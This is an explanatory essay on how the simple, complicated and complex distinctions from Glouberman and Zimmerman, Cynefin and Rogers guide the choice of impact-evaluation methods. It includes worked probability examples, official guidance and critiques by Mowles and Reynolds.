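# Simple, complicated and complex problems as a guide to choosing impact-evaluation methods

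## Results chains and the three kinds of problem

An impact evaluation studies what difference a programme, such as a vaccination drive, school meals or job training, made compared with what would have happened without it. Before choosing a method, an evaluator has to decide what kind of programme it is, commonly by asking whether it tackles a simple, a complicated or a complex problem. Evaluators took these terms from a literature that gives them narrower meanings than the increasing levels of difficulty they describe in ordinary speech. They use them mainly to judge whether a straight line from spending to benefit adequately describes the programme.

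### The straight line

Evaluators call that line a results chain: a one-way sequence from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to impact. Suppose a town's fire service gives away smoke alarms. The inputs are money, alarms and firefighters' hours. The activity is visiting homes and fixing alarms to ceilings. The output is what the service delivers directly, say 4,000 homes with a working alarm. The outcome is a change in what happens to people as a result: when a fire starts at night, they wake and get out sooner. The impact is fewer deaths from house fires. On one line:

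money and staff time → home visits → 4,000 working alarms → earlier escape → fewer deaths

Each arrow in a results chain represents an assumption that one step will lead to the next, and any of these assumptions can be wrong. In a smoke-alarm programme, the money may arrive when alarms are out of stock, or firefighters may visit when nobody is home. An alarm may be installed but stop working because nobody replaces the flat battery. Or the alarms may work, but in the homes of careful people who were unlikely to have a fire, while the households most at risk turned the firefighters away.

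Even if every step in the chain happens as planned, the evaluator still doesn't know how much the programme achieved. Measuring that requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. Some families would have bought an alarm anyway, and deaths may have been falling because fewer people smoke in bed. If deaths drop from ten a year to six, but would have dropped to eight regardless, the programme prevented two deaths a year, not four. Evaluators can't observe the counterfactual directly, so they estimate it, for instance from a similar town that handed out no alarms, or by drawing lots to decide which streets get alarms first and comparing them with the streets still waiting.

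A results chain is the simplest form of logic model, a diagram of how planners expect a programme to work. Fuller logic models include branches, outside conditions and arrows that run backwards. The smoke-alarm programme might need one of these. If burnt toast keeps setting off the alarms, people take the batteries out and complain to their neighbours, who then refuse the next visit. This is a feedback loop, because the results of earlier visits affect later ones. A results chain cannot show feedback loops or emergent outcomes, which are results that nobody could have specified at the start because they took shape during the work. Neither omission does much harm for smoke alarms, but the division into three kinds of problem is an attempt to identify when such omissions would.

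### The recipe, the rocket and the child

In *Complicated and Complex Systems* (2002), Sholom Glouberman and Brenda Zimmerman explained the distinction by comparing three tasks: following a recipe, sending a rocket to the moon, and raising a child.

| | Recipe (simple) | Moon rocket (complicated) | Child (complex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Essential | Necessary, but often not enough | Of limited use |
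| Expertise | Not required, though a good cook succeeds more often | Required at a high level, in several fields | Helpful, but no guarantee of success and not a condition of it |
| Carry-over to the next attempt | Testing makes the recipe easy to repeat | One success makes the next more likely | One success brings experience but no assurance |
| Certainty of outcome | The best recipes work every time | High | The outcome stays uncertain |

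A simple problem may require some technique and vocabulary, which the cook has to learn once. A complicated problem contains simple ones and adds scale, specialist knowledge and the work of coordinating the specialists. A complex problem can contain both simple and complicated ones. Glouberman and Zimmerman write that it also has local conditions unique to the case, parts that depend on one another, effects out of proportion to their causes, and a capacity to adapt as circumstances change. They also insist that people can approach all three kinds of problem with some optimism, just as parents look forward to raising children.

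The step from complicated to complex is therefore not a matter of more parts. Zimmerman said so outright in a recorded conversation a few months later, Zimmerman, Rykert and Lipmanowicz's *Complicated And Complex Systems* (2002), where she called it "a qualitative shift". With a rocket, engineers can work out the parts and then join them. In a complex system, she argued, the relationships drive the whole and the parts are what the relationships produce. (Parents could hire experts to raise their children and coordinate them well, she added, and the therapy industry would thrive thirty years on.)

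Glouberman and Zimmerman also borrow a medical example from Halstead Holman, a physician at Stanford, who contrasted acute with chronic disease. An acute disease tends to start abruptly, doctors can often identify its causes, and a specific treatment is likely to return the patient to normal health. A complex chronic disease comes on slowly from several causes that change over the years. It has no cure, and managing it depends as much on what the patient knows and does as on the doctor.

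Carry-over is the most useful of the table's four rows to an evaluator, who can check it against a record of past attempts. The record can show whether the tenth attempt went better than the first, provided someone has defined what counts as another attempt at the same thing, whereas judging how much expertise a task needs is more subjective. Certainty of outcome is a poorer guide than it looks, because chance can make an outcome uncertain even when the problem isn't complex. If an operation succeeds in nine patients out of ten, no patient can be sure of the result, but if that rate holds from year to year and from hospital to hospital, the operation is like the rocket rather than the child. Comparing treated with untreated patients deals with chance quite well.

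Glouberman and Zimmerman are less careful on this point in the longer lists that follow their opening table. There they describe complicated systems as "deterministic", with simple causality and intended outcomes, and complex systems as "probabilistic", with mutual causality and emergent outcomes. They gathered these items from earlier books on complex systems and say they grouped them for heuristic purposes. No single item is therefore enough to classify a problem, and an evaluator who relied on "probabilistic" alone would classify much of medicine as complex.

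### What the paper was for

Glouberman and Zimmerman distinguished the three kinds of problem in a discussion paper on reforming Medicare, Canada's public health insurance, not as advice to evaluators. The Commission on the Future of Health Care in Canada published the paper in July 2002. Fifteen years earlier, Canadians had been among the people most satisfied with their health care. After a decade of restructuring, public confidence had fallen, and the World Health Organization's 2000 ranking of health systems had put Canada 30th. Glouberman and Zimmerman argued that health experts knew the system was not simple but treated it as complicated rather than complex, and that the rational plans they drew up for it made things worse.

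Their main evidence is that governments with similar troubles did opposite things. Most Canadian provinces were merging independent hospitals into regional bodies to improve efficiency, while Britain was breaking up a regional system for the same reason. Britain was also separating those who paid for care from those who provided it, while in the United States insurers were buying up providers. They reason that if health care were like a moon rocket, experts would have found one structure that worked everywhere, regardless of local history.

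The argument is weaker than it first appears, because one would also expect opposite policies if the problem were complicated but still unsolved, or if politicians were following their convictions and ignoring the experts. Glouberman and Zimmerman say that many of the reforms came from ideological commitment to markets or to regulation. Their two case studies, Brazil's response to AIDS and the French health system, are also only illustrations. France topped the 2000 ranking after resisting large-scale restructuring, but they say they are not claiming that the features of its system caused its success.

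Their remarks on diagrams have lasted better, and connect a paper on Canadian politics to the results chain. Researchers often draw the influences on health as boxes joined by arrows, which are based on statistical correlations. Glouberman and Zimmerman object that such diagrams suggest predictable causation, when there is often little proof of which way the causation runs and the factors also affect one another. In their example, pressure on crowded emergency rooms brings them more money, which is taken from other services, including non-urgent care and social support. People who lose that support then go to the emergency room, so the pressure rises and the cycle repeats.

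A results chain for the extra money would run from funds to staff to shorter waits, and every link in it could hold. An evaluator who measured waiting times after six months might report a success even as the cuts elsewhere were building up demand that would lengthen waits again. The chain would miss this because it ends at shorter waits and includes only the effects of the extra money.

Ontario's Health Services Restructuring Commission worked through nine steps, from determining net expenses to establishing the cost of the reconfigured system, and finished each step before starting the next. Glouberman and Zimmerman argue that this sequence rests on the assumption that feedback will be a minor irritation at most, and they point out that an error in an early step can multiply through the later ones.

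They went no further than this towards evaluation. Patricia Rogers, an Australian evaluation scholar, later turned the distinction into guidance on logic models, and Chris Mowles, a British management scholar, objected to how evaluators had used it.

### Cynefin

Many evaluators met the same words through Cynefin (pronounced kuh-NEV-in), a framework for decision-makers that Dave Snowden began to develop in the late 1990s while working on knowledge management at IBM. The Welsh word literally means habitat or place, and Snowden uses it for the many attachments, most of them half noticed, that shape how a person sees a situation. According to the Cynefin wiki, which Snowden's company built for users of the framework, he first called it a framework in 1999 and took his initial inspiration from the management theorist Max Boisot, who had separated settings where people could in principle predict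 cause and effect from settings where they could not.

Kurtz and Snowden gave the fullest early account in *The new dynamics of strategy*, published in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 2003. They argue that management tools are built on three assumptions that hold in some settings but are applied everywhere: that cause and effect can be discovered, that people choose rationally, and that whoever acquires a capability intends to use it. The first assumption matters most for evaluation because it justifies "best practice". If a manager can establish what caused a past success, she can prescribe it for the future.

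Cynefin distinguishes directed order from a second kind of order, called "un-order", which arises when many actors interact with nobody in charge. For example, a flock of birds holds its shape because each bird follows a few simple rules. The framework has two ordered domains, two un-ordered domains and a fifth in the middle.

| Domain, current name | Earlier names | Cause and effect | What to do |
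|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Known, simple, obvious | Repeatable, and evident to any reasonable person | Sense, categorise, respond |
| Complicated | Knowable | Stable, but spread over time and space or familiar only to experts | Sense, analyse, respond |
| Complex | (unchanged) | Coherent in hindsight, with no promise of repetition | Probe, sense, respond |
| Chaotic | Chaos | No relation that anyone can perceive | Act, sense, respond |
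| Confused | Disorder | People cannot tell, or cannot agree, which of the other four applies | Settle that first |

When a borrower pays less than the amount due, a clerk notices the shortfall (sense), identifies the type of case under the loan terms (categorise) and does what the terms prescribe (respond). If payments instead fell across a whole region for no obvious reason, the clerk would have no rule to apply, and an analyst would need to study the figures before the bank responded. Both problems have an answer that can be found. In the original scheme, "known" meant known to the organisation, not necessarily to each member. An employee may not know the company's policy on travel to Iceland but still be sure that it has one.

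In the complex domain, analysis comes too late or misleads, because a pattern that looks logical afterwards was only one of several that could have become stable. Kurtz and Snowden recommend starting with small interventions, or "probes", to reveal possible patterns. The decision-maker then strengthens the good patterns and disrupts the bad ones. They illustrate this with an anecdote, told without a date or any measurement, about a group of West Point graduates who had to run playtime in a kindergarten. The graduates set objectives, prepared backup plans, tried to impose order on the children's play, and produced chaos. They then watched experienced teachers, who allowed some freedom at the start before stabilising the kinds of play they wanted and breaking up the kinds they did not.

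In a chaotic situation, the decision-maker has no time to investigate and no pattern to wait for, so they act at once to reduce the turbulence and then look at what the action did. A forceful intervention may restore order, and several interventions at once may create new patterns that move the situation into the complex domain.

The middle domain describes the people more than the situation. Kurtz and Snowden observe that when a group disagrees about a problem, each member tends to pull it towards the domain that suits them, and pulls harder the more important the issue is. Those who like stable order write rules, experts call for more research, politicians widen their contacts, and would-be dictators seek control.

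### Why the names kept changing

The 2003 names were known, knowable, complex and chaos, and people asked at the time why they were not simple, complicated, complex and chaotic. Kurtz and Snowden answered that the mismatch was deliberate, because uniform names would hide a difference between the two sides. What matters on the ordered side is whether a group can use its knowledge at once or must spend time acquiring it, while on the other side it is how the parts interact.

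Within a few years Snowden had adopted the names they had declined. By 2007, when he and Mary Boone introduced Cynefin to a wide readership in the *Harvard Business Review*, the ordered domains were called simple and complicated. He later explained in the Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David’s Day 2019 (1 of 5)* (2019) that the old names had confused ontology, the nature of things, with epistemology, how people know them. "Simple" then gave way to "obvious", because one can act simply in any domain (handing a complicated matter to the right expert is simple enough) and the word did not describe cause and effect. In the Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David’s Day 2020 (1 of 5)* (2020) he proposed replacing "obvious" with "clear" and "disorder" with "confused", partly to distinguish disorder more clearly from chaos. He also added "aporetic" for staying puzzled on purpose until a new idea comes.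 Both replacements were still only likely at that point. A year later, in the Cynefin Company's *Cynefin St David’s 2021 (1 of 3)* (2021), he treated them as settled and said that disorder had always been problematic.

Snowden wrote in 2020 that the boundary between clear and complicated concerns human perception and knowledge and, unlike the other boundaries, is not a phase change. The same programme can therefore be clear to a veteran and complicated to a newcomer, even if they agree on the facts about it. The boundary between complicated and complex is meant to lie in the system itself, so two people who disagree about which side a programme falls on cannot both be right.

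### Where the two schemes part

Glouberman and Zimmerman describe three kinds of problem in three columns, and readers are meant to decide which description fits their problem. Kurtz and Snowden reject that use for Cynefin. They distinguish frameworks for categorising, such as a management textbook's four-box grid in which the upper right-hand box is the best, from frameworks for making sense of a situation, in which no domain is better than another and the value lies in the discussion. In a typical session, participants gather concrete items that bear on an issue, such as events, decisions, beliefs and anecdotes. They use the domains to discuss these items, and they learn something about their team when they disagree about where an item belongs.

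Cynefin also describes how situations move between domains. Anything knowable can become known with enough time and money, and people can push a complex situation into order and hold it there. The Cynefin wiki's *Cynefin Domains* describes the most stable pattern as constant movement back and forth between complex and complicated, with some matters passing into the clear domain once they have settled. The table of recipe, rocket and child doesn't include this movement and has no equivalent of chaos or confusion.

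In both schemes, real situations are mixtures. Glouberman and Zimmerman hold that a complex problem can contain simple and complicated ones. Kurtz and Snowden expect order and un-order to occur together, just as an organisation's formal chain of command coexists with its informal networks of trust. Either view is a reason to classify each part of a programme separately rather than give the whole programme one label.

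The two vocabularies differ on feedback, so a reader who treats them as one can go wrong. Glouberman and Zimmerman count feedback loops among the marks of a complex system and use the emergency-room cycle as their illustration. Kurtz and Snowden put systems thinking, the discipline that draws such loops, in the knowable domain, and complain that people too often confuse it with complexity theory. They do not discuss emergency rooms, but by their placement, a four-step cycle that an analyst can draw and that repeats the same way each time looks complicated, because an expert could find it and a minister could break it. Any feedback loop makes a one-way results chain inadequate, but whether it also prevents prediction depends on whether the loop's structure stays the same.

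### How far anyone has tested Cynefin

Kurtz and Snowden wrote that Cynefin's value lies "not so much in logical arguments or empirical verifications" as in its effect on how people make sense of things and make decisions. They based this claim on several years of action research, meaning research done while working with clients, and did not present Cynefin as a tested theory. Similarly, the Cynefin wiki lists "Cynefin is a model" as a common misconception, on the grounds that Cynefin was not designed to describe or predict how anything works.

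Researchers have still used Cynefin widely. *Make it complicated*, a study of change in a hospital's obstetrics and gynaecology services, drew 1,100 codes from documents and field notes and analysed the changes with Cynefin and a theory of leadership. *Amidst Uncertainty -- or Not?* (2021) used Cynefin's domains to analyse founders' decisions in early-stage software start-ups, and disputed the view that start-ups operate somewhere between complex and chaotic. In *Understanding the processes involved in sepsis recognition across clinical contexts*, the researchers noticed partway through their analysis that nurses' ways of recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, resembled Cynefin's domains, and organised their findings accordingly. They also found that a nurse's reasoning often stayed in one domain only for a while.

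These studies apply the five domains without testing whether they are right. Each shows that a researcher can sort material into the domains, which is easy because they are broad enough to fit most material. The sepsis study adds a useful caution that a label may fit one moment in a task but not the whole task. The start-up study shows that informed people can classify the same kind of work differently.

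A validation study could instead give the same written cases to people working separately and count how often they chose the same domain. Or it could give the framework to a randomly chosen half of a set of teams and compare their decisions with those of the other half. The second design would be an impact evaluation of Cynefin itself, and it would test the benefit that Kurtz and Snowden claim. One can fairly reject a demand for predictions by saying that Cynefin is not a model, but that reply doesn't address either of these tests.

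Critics have mostly objected to the framework's terms. Joseph Firestone and Mark McElroy, in a 2003 book on knowledge management, found the framework confusing and thought it needed a more rigorous foundation. Bob Williams and Richard Hummelbrunner, in a 2010 handbook of systems methods, recorded the complaint that words such as "known", "knowable", "sense" and "categorise" are ambiguous. Snowden himself dropped "known" and "knowable", for reasons that largely overlap with this complaint.

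Tom Graves, a consultant and a friendlier critic, called Cynefin one of the most useful conceptual tools he had. But he argued in Tetradian's *More on chaos and Cynefin* (2010), and in the exchanges around it, that the framework offered little in the chaotic domain beyond leaving it as fast as possible for the simple or the complex. He wanted it to treat chaos with the same discipline as the other domains. Snowden replied in the Cynefin Company's *Falcons and white feathered pigeons* that Graves had confused chaos, in the sense of randomness, with complexity when it came to choosing what to do. In December 2024, however, Snowden allowed that he might have been overconfident in thinking his use of the word "chaos" was clear, and he separated several meanings of it.

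Evaluators who use these labels to choose a method need more precise definitions than management teams do. If managers put a problem in different domains, the argument that follows is the purpose of the exercise, and they can continue it until they agree on a next step. If one evaluator calls a programme complicated and another calls it complex, they will draw different diagrams and collect different data, and may reach different conclusions about whether it worked.

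## How evaluators match methods to the kind of problem

Rogers (2008), in *Using Programme Theory to Evaluate Complicated and Complex Aspects of Interventions*, defined the labels more exactly for evaluators. She began with Glouberman and Zimmerman's examples of a recipe, a rocket and a child, then identified five features of programmes, which she called aspects, that a straight results chain would misrepresent. A programme is complicated if several agencies run it, if several causes must work at the same time, or if different causes work in different places. It is complex if results feed back on their causes, sometimes with disproportionate effects, or if outcomes emerge as the programme proceeds.

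Like Glouberman and Zimmerman, Rogers held that something complex may have simple parts, so she advised evaluators to classify aspects of a programme rather than the programme as a whole. In the smoke-alarm programme, fixing an alarm to a ceiling is simple. Complaints lead neighbours to refuse the next visit, and this feedback loop is complex by her definition. An evaluator who has separated the two can count working alarms in the ordinary way and interview only the households that refused.

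She would keep the plain chain for parts that staff control tightly, that researchers understand well and that vary little from place to place. She also accepts it as a rough statement of intent, as long as nobody mistakes it for an accurate model. Outside those limits, staff may meet a target in ways that defeat its purpose. *Handling complexity in policy evaluation*, a guide for British officials by Bicket, Christie and colleagues, gives an example from the National Health Service in the 1990s. New waiting-time targets, introduced with extra money, cut waits significantly, but some places met the targets through new screening and reporting practices that hardly changed how long patients waited overall.

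### Three complicated aspects and two complex ones

When several agencies run a programme, Rogers sees mainly a logistical problem. The agencies have to agree on what to measure and then measure it, but they can all use one logic model. Each agency can report its own figures, and the evaluator can add them up.

Simultaneous causal strands are paths that must all succeed. Rogers's example is a maternal and child health service whose staff taught parents about feeding, including when to introduce solid food, and also tried to build the parents' confidence. These aims sometimes conflicted. Staff wanted the logic model to include both strands so they could explain to new colleagues and other agencies why they couldn't just push the nutrition message harder.

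Causal strands are alternatives when any one of them may be enough to produce the result, often depending on the setting. For example, security cameras can reduce car theft by drawing more drivers into a half-empty car park, where the drivers' presence deters thieves. Cameras can also help the police catch thieves, which reduces theft where few others are waiting to replace those caught. Most diagrams would show these two paths as parallel rows of boxes and arrows, like the two strands of the health service, even though the health service needs both strands and the car park needs only one.

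With feedback, an early success creates the conditions for a larger one, so the evaluator has to look for small changes early and keep tracking them. Rogers groups thresholds with feedback. Bicket and colleagues mention a six-week weight-loss programme that worked, while a three-week version with similar content had little effect rather than half the effect.

Rogers uses "emergent outcomes" to mean outcomes that take shape only as people do the work, as when a project builds a community's capacity to organise and the residents then decide what to organise for. She does not count a pattern that was there all along, which researchers slowly notice and can then use to predict the next case. Evaluators cannot take a "before" measurement of an outcome nobody has thought of yet, and they may need to draw a series of logic models as the plans change. Rogers adds that emergent outcomes need not be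 a sign of bad management. That is fair, but any programme that has missed its targets could use the same point as an excuse. Evaluators can guard against this by dating each version of the logic model and recording what staff expect before the results come in.

### What the aspects do to the arithmetic

Suppose a programme trains farmers to grow a new variety of maize. A farmer attends the training with probability 0.8, plants the seed after attending with probability 0.5, and gets a larger harvest after planting with probability 0.4. The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. Multiplying is correct if each figure describes farmers for whom the earlier links held. If the 0.5 came from a survey of all farmers, the evaluator would have to assume that attendance and planting are independent, which is unlikely because the training is meant to get farmers to plant the seed.

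We can add a second path, cheap fertiliser, which succeeds with probability 0.10. If either path is enough, the farmer misses out only when both fail, so the chance of success is 1 − (0.84 × 0.90) = 0.244. If both are needed, because the new maize grows well only with fertiliser, the chance is 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.016. The same two rows of boxes on a diagram can therefore represent either case, although the chance of success is about 15 times higher in the first.

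Both results assume that the paths succeed or fail independently, but a drought or a dishonest supplier could easily ruin both paths. Without that assumption, the chance of success is between 0.16 and 0.26 if either path is enough, and between zero and 0.10 if both are needed. The assumption matters more when both are needed, because the true chance could be six times the calculated one.

The programme's measured impact also depends on how the paths are arranged. Suppose the fertiliser is on sale whether or not the training takes place, and farmers have no other way to increase their harvest.

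| Arrangement | Chance of success with the training | Chance without it | Difference the training makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training is the only path | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Either path is enough | 0.244 | 0.10 | 0.144 |
| Both paths are needed | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 |

The training is equally good in all three rows. Rogers warns that counterfactual reasoning may be inappropriate where there are alternative ways to reach an outcome. The table suggests a narrower warning. Comparing farmers with and without the training still correctly shows what difference it made, but a small difference doesn't show that the training path has failed. If the fertiliser path succeeded with probability 0.95, the same training would raise the overall chance of success only to 0.958.

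Averages are misleading when the path that works depends on the setting. Suppose only the training path works in dry districts, where the chance of success is 0.16, and only the fertiliser path works in wet ones, where it is 0.10. With equal numbers of farmers in each, the programme's average is 0.13, which is too low for the dry districts and too high for the wet ones.

Involving many agencies is merely a logistical problem if one agency's failure doesn't harm the others. If ten districts each have a 0.95 chance of success, an evaluator should expect 9.5 successes on average. But if the programme fails unless all ten succeed, its chance of success is about 0.60, assuming the districts' results are independent. Rogers makes this point about river blindness, because worms that survive in one area can reinfest the rest.

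The two complex aspects, feedback and emergence, prevent evaluators from assigning a fixed probability to every link in the causal chain. With feedback, a link's probability changes over time. For example, farmers who see a neighbour's good harvest become more likely to plant the seed next season. If the outcome has yet to emerge, evaluators cannot identify the last link, so they cannot estimate its probability.

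### Striga and the Health Action Zones

Rogers expected evaluators to struggle most with programmes that were both complicated and complex, and she described two that turned out differently. The first aimed to control striga, a parasitic weed that she calls the most severe biological constraint on growing cereals in sub-Saharan Africa. Controlling it takes a combination of measures suited to local conditions. The programme ran at many sites while researchers were still learning what worked. Boru Douthwaite and colleagues drew a logic model in which villagers and researchers repeatedly built knowledge and used it. The participants also monitored their own progress, which Douthwaite's team came to regard as necessary for managing projects in such conditions.

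The second was England's Health Action Zones, local partnerships meant to reduce inequalities in health. Their evaluators planned to use a theory of change, an explicit account of how and why a programme should produce its results. Marian Barnes and colleagues found at least seven kinds of complexity in the zones. For example, partnerships spanned organisations and levels of government, the zones had to show quick results while aiming at long-term change, and people held different theories of change even within a single project. It was also unclear whether the wider organisational change the zones were meant to set off counted as part of the programme. Barnes and colleagues concluded that the evaluation had stretched the approach until it was "both methodologically and theoretically fragile".

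The difference probably lies in what people agreed on. Everyone in the striga programme could recognise success as less weed and more grain. The methods varied from village to village, but one diagram of the learning cycle could cover them all. In the Health Action Zones, people disputed the causes of the problem and could not agree where the programme ended, so a more flexible diagram would not have resolved the main difficulty. Rogers reports something similar from Finland, where a reviewer found that evaluations of European Social Fund projects had concentrated on outputs such as new networks and neglected whether these reduced unemployment.

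Two cases cannot establish this explanation, and Rogers offers hers as illustrations rather than best practice. The people who judged the striga model favourably had also helped to design it. A stronger test would compare villages' decisions and grain harvests with and without the model.

### The usual matching

Rogers mostly matched aspects to diagrams. Bob Williams, co-author of the 2010 handbook that recorded complaints about Cynefin's terms, took the idea further in guest posts on the website of Snowden's firm, the Cynefin Company (*Bob Williams Thinking*; Vinson, 2011, *Cynefin and systems thinking*). In an early post, he assigned a single logic model to simple aspects and several to complicated ones. For complex aspects, he suggested replacing the theory of change with a "theory of action", a description of how people will respond as events unfold.

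Evaluators commonly extend this to methods of collecting and analysing evidence, roughly as follows.

| Usual category | Method | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Performance monitoring | Staff track chosen indicators against targets set at the start. |
| Simple | Randomised controlled trial | Evaluators draw lots to decide who gets the programme, then compare the two groups. |
| Simple | Difference-in-differences | Evaluators compare the change among participants with the change over the same period in a similar group outside the programme. |
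| Complicated | Realist evaluation | Evaluators ask what in the programme leads people to act differently, and in which settings. |
| Complicated | Contribution analysis | Evaluators set out the expected causal chain with its assumptions and risks, then check how well the evidence supports the programme's part in the result. |
| Complicated | Qualitative comparative analysis | Evaluators compare a set of cases to find which combinations of conditions are necessary or sufficient for success. |
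| Complex | Developmental evaluation | An evaluator joins the design team and feeds back findings while the programme is still changing. |
| Complex | Outcome harvesting | Evaluators collect evidence of what has changed, then work backwards to see whether the programme contributed. |
| Complex | Most significant change | Participants tell stories of change and groups of stakeholders choose the most important, which shows what they value. |
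| Complex | Computational modelling | Analysts simulate how people or organisations interact, with and without the programme. |

The main problem with this table is that its methods are meant for different questions. Evaluators use a trial to estimate how much difference a programme made, realist evaluation to explain why and for whom, and the most-significant-change technique to learn what people care about. An evaluator who replaces the trial with stories because the programme is complex no longer estimates how much difference it made, and the people who commissioned the evaluation may not notice until they receive the final report.

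### What official guidance recommends

In their supplement to the Magenta Book, the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, Bicket and colleagues write that there is no mechanical way to choose a design. They ask officials to weigh the purpose of the evaluation, the attributes of the system and what is feasible. Qualitative comparative analysis, for instance, becomes difficult with fewer than five or ten cases, even when it suits the problem.

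They agree with part of the usual matching of methods to problems. For relatively simple policies they suggest trials, comparisons without random allocation, or statistical methods. But they add that these methods won't explain why a policy worked, so even a simple policy may also need realist evaluation or a comparison of cases. Where people neither understand the system well nor agree about it, they recommend mapping it with those involved and feeding findings back quickly. They mention the three kinds of problem only briefly and organise most of their advice by particular difficulties, suggesting, for example, realist methods for sensitivity to context and modelling for feedback and tipping points. This is close to Rogers's advice to work aspect by aspect.

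They depart from her on one point, writing that complexity usually rises with the number of actions, organisations and government departments involved. Zimmerman had denied that having more parts makes a problem complex, and Rogers classed multiple agencies as complicated rather than complex for the same reason. An official who relied on their claim could label a large but predictable programme complex and pay for methods it didn't need.

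The British guidance is still in force. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), published in May, lists the complexity guide among its supplements. *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book* (Dunton, 2026) reports that officials called the new edition the most significant revision since 2020, but the supplement seems to have changed little. Its web page lists an update in July 2025, which only added an HTML version, according to the change log in GovDiff's *The Magenta Book* (2026).

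The American equivalent is *Complexity-Aware Monitoring* (2018), a discussion note from the US Agency for International Development. It repeats Rogers's advice to classify each aspect individually and recommends ordinary performance monitoring for the simple and complicated ones. For complex aspects, it advises adding monitoring that can detect unintended outcomes, causes outside the programme and changes that do not follow a steady line. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, an earlier version of the note described five such approaches, including outcome harvesting and most significant change. This guidance covers monitoring, which tracks what is happening, so an impact evaluation would still need some estimate of the counterfactual.

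To identify a complex aspect, USAID asked its staff how certain people were about how to solve a problem and how far those involved agreed on it. The note applies both questions to vaccination:

| Part of the work | Certainty | Agreement | USAID's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vaccine stimulating immunity | High | High | Simple |
| Delivery through a weak health system to people who want vaccines | Low | High | Technically complicated |
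| Delivery through a well-resourced system to people who resist them | High | Low | Socially complicated |
| Delivery through a weak system to people who resist them | Low | Low | Complex |

The last row is complex because it combines the difficulties of the two rows above it. In Rogers's terms, two difficulties are only complicated unless they interact. For example, if late or spoiled vaccines make parents more suspicious, and they turn the next team away, the programme has a feedback loop. Engineers can work on bad roads while trusted local doctors work with reluctant parents if the two obstacles are separate. USAID's two questions would label both situations complex.

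The note no longer guides an agency's work, because the Trump administration closed USAID and dismissed some 95 per cent of its staff (Ingram, 2026, *Aid in an Era of Disruption*). The closure also put the agency's evaluation reports at risk. AidData's *Before reimagining development data, remember what we've learned* announced an archive of about 4,500 reports published between 2000 and 2023. Researchers could use it to check whether evaluators who called their programmes complex chose different methods.

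### Whether complexity rules out randomised trials

Evaluators who match methods to the kind of problem usually reserve randomised trials for simple ones. Bicket and colleagues describe the reasoning that experiments rely on controlling outside influences, which may be an important part of the explanation in a complex programme. But a trial in the field does not hold outside influences constant. Random assignment spreads them across the two groups, so with enough participants the groups differ only by chance, apart from the programme. The objection conflates concerns about whether the comparison is valid, whether participants affect one another, and whether the result will hold elsewhere.

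Evaluators can make a valid comparison without understanding the causal path. Suppose they randomly choose half of 200 villages for a farming programme and measure the harvests in all of them five years later. Within each village, farmers may have copied one another, argued, given up and started again. The comparison still estimates the programme's average effect, including the effects of any feedback loops. The programme can also vary between villages, since evaluators can randomly assign "a local team that does what it thinks best".

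Bicket and colleagues describe a failed experimental evaluation of a programme to help disabled people into work. Local organisations adapted the service to their clients and the jobs available, and recruited different kinds of people. The evaluators struggled to define the programme and to collect uniform data from participants and a control group. Randomly assigning each organisation's recruits to the programme or the control group would have dealt with the differences in recruitment, but the result would have been an average over several versions of the service.

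Interference, where one person's participation changes another person's outcome, is a more serious threat. Imagine a town with 200 jobseekers and 100 vacancies. Evaluators randomly choose half the jobseekers to receive interview coaching, and 60 of the coached people find work, compared with 40 of the others. The trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points, but the same 100 vacancies would have been filled without the coaching, which only changed who got them. Interference can also hide a benefit. In another of Bicket and colleagues' examples, evaluators compared a group that received new financial resources with one that did not and found no significant difference. They later realised that the two groups had important connections and that the second was receiving other kinds of support.

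Evaluators can often deal with interference by randomising whole towns rather than individuals, so that most interaction stays within each town. This leaves them fewer units to compare, only twenty if 4,000 people are spread across twenty towns, and the method fails if effects cross town boundaries. Evaluators cannot randomise a single national reform unless the government introduces it in stages.

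Even a perfect trial doesn't establish whether its results will hold in new settings. The maize programme's average effect of 0.13 would be a poor forecast for a country where every district is dry. Complexity makes forecasting harder because a result may depend on unrecorded local history. Findings from a case study of one dry district may not transfer either, and a trial that covers many districts can at least show how the effect varies. To explain the variation, evaluators would combine the trial with realist methods, as Bicket and colleagues recommend.

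Emergent outcomes cause a separate difficulty because evaluators running a trial normally choose their main measure in advance. If residents are to decide for themselves what a community project is for, that measure may not capture the purpose they choose. A broad measure such as household income helps only if the project eventually affects income. Bicket and colleagues themselves allow that experiments can be useful in complex settings when one element can be isolated and roughly standardised and the wider context is stable. These conditions are stricter than a valid comparison requires.

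### Whether the sorting protects the evaluator

Chris Mowles objects to sorting problems into simple, complicated and complex. In *Complex, but not quite complex enough* (2014), he argues that all human interaction is complex, so an evaluator cannot pick out some programmes, or some parts of them, as simple. People always adapt to one another, and what happens emerges from how their intentions interact, however tightly somebody has planned the programme. He also disputes the standard examples, arguing that sending a rocket to the moon involved improvisation, disagreement and occasional catastrophe, and that no recipe is so clear that a cook always knows what to do.

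He also suggests why evaluators like the scheme. If all human activity is unpredictable, so is evaluation, and the evaluator can no longer stand outside the programme as a rational designer. Sorting problems into three kinds lets evaluators admit complexity only where they choose and carry on as before everywhere else. His main targets include Rogers, whose response to complexity, as he reads it, is to make the logic model more "flexible".

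Mowles disagrees with some writers on management and evaluation who recommend giving people a few simple rules and letting good results emerge. These writers take the idea from a computer simulation of flocking birds. Mowles points out that the simulated birds are all identical and all follow the same rules, so they only ever flock. People differ, and they misread even simple rules.

Martin Reynolds, a systems scholar, is also suspicious about whom the sorting serves. In *(Breaking) The Iron Triangle of Evaluation* (2015), he accepts that ideas from complexity science help evaluators look beyond a programme's direct effects. But he objects to combining them with a narrow "contingency approach", in which evaluators choose methods according to the type of situation. He thinks the combination can support an "iron triangle", a term for harmful power relations, of which the military–industrial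 complex is the best-known example.

Mowles's premise is hard to deny as a description of people, but it does not follow that the differences between programmes are too small to matter. Cooks interpret recipes, for example, and their cakes still usually rise. Glouberman and Zimmerman claimed that one successful rocket launch makes the next more likely to succeed, and Apollo 13 does not refute this, since all four later moon missions landed as planned. Even if every programme is complex, an evaluator still has to decide whether to assess the smoke alarms by counting working batteries or by observing for a year, and Mowles's premise does not help with that decision.

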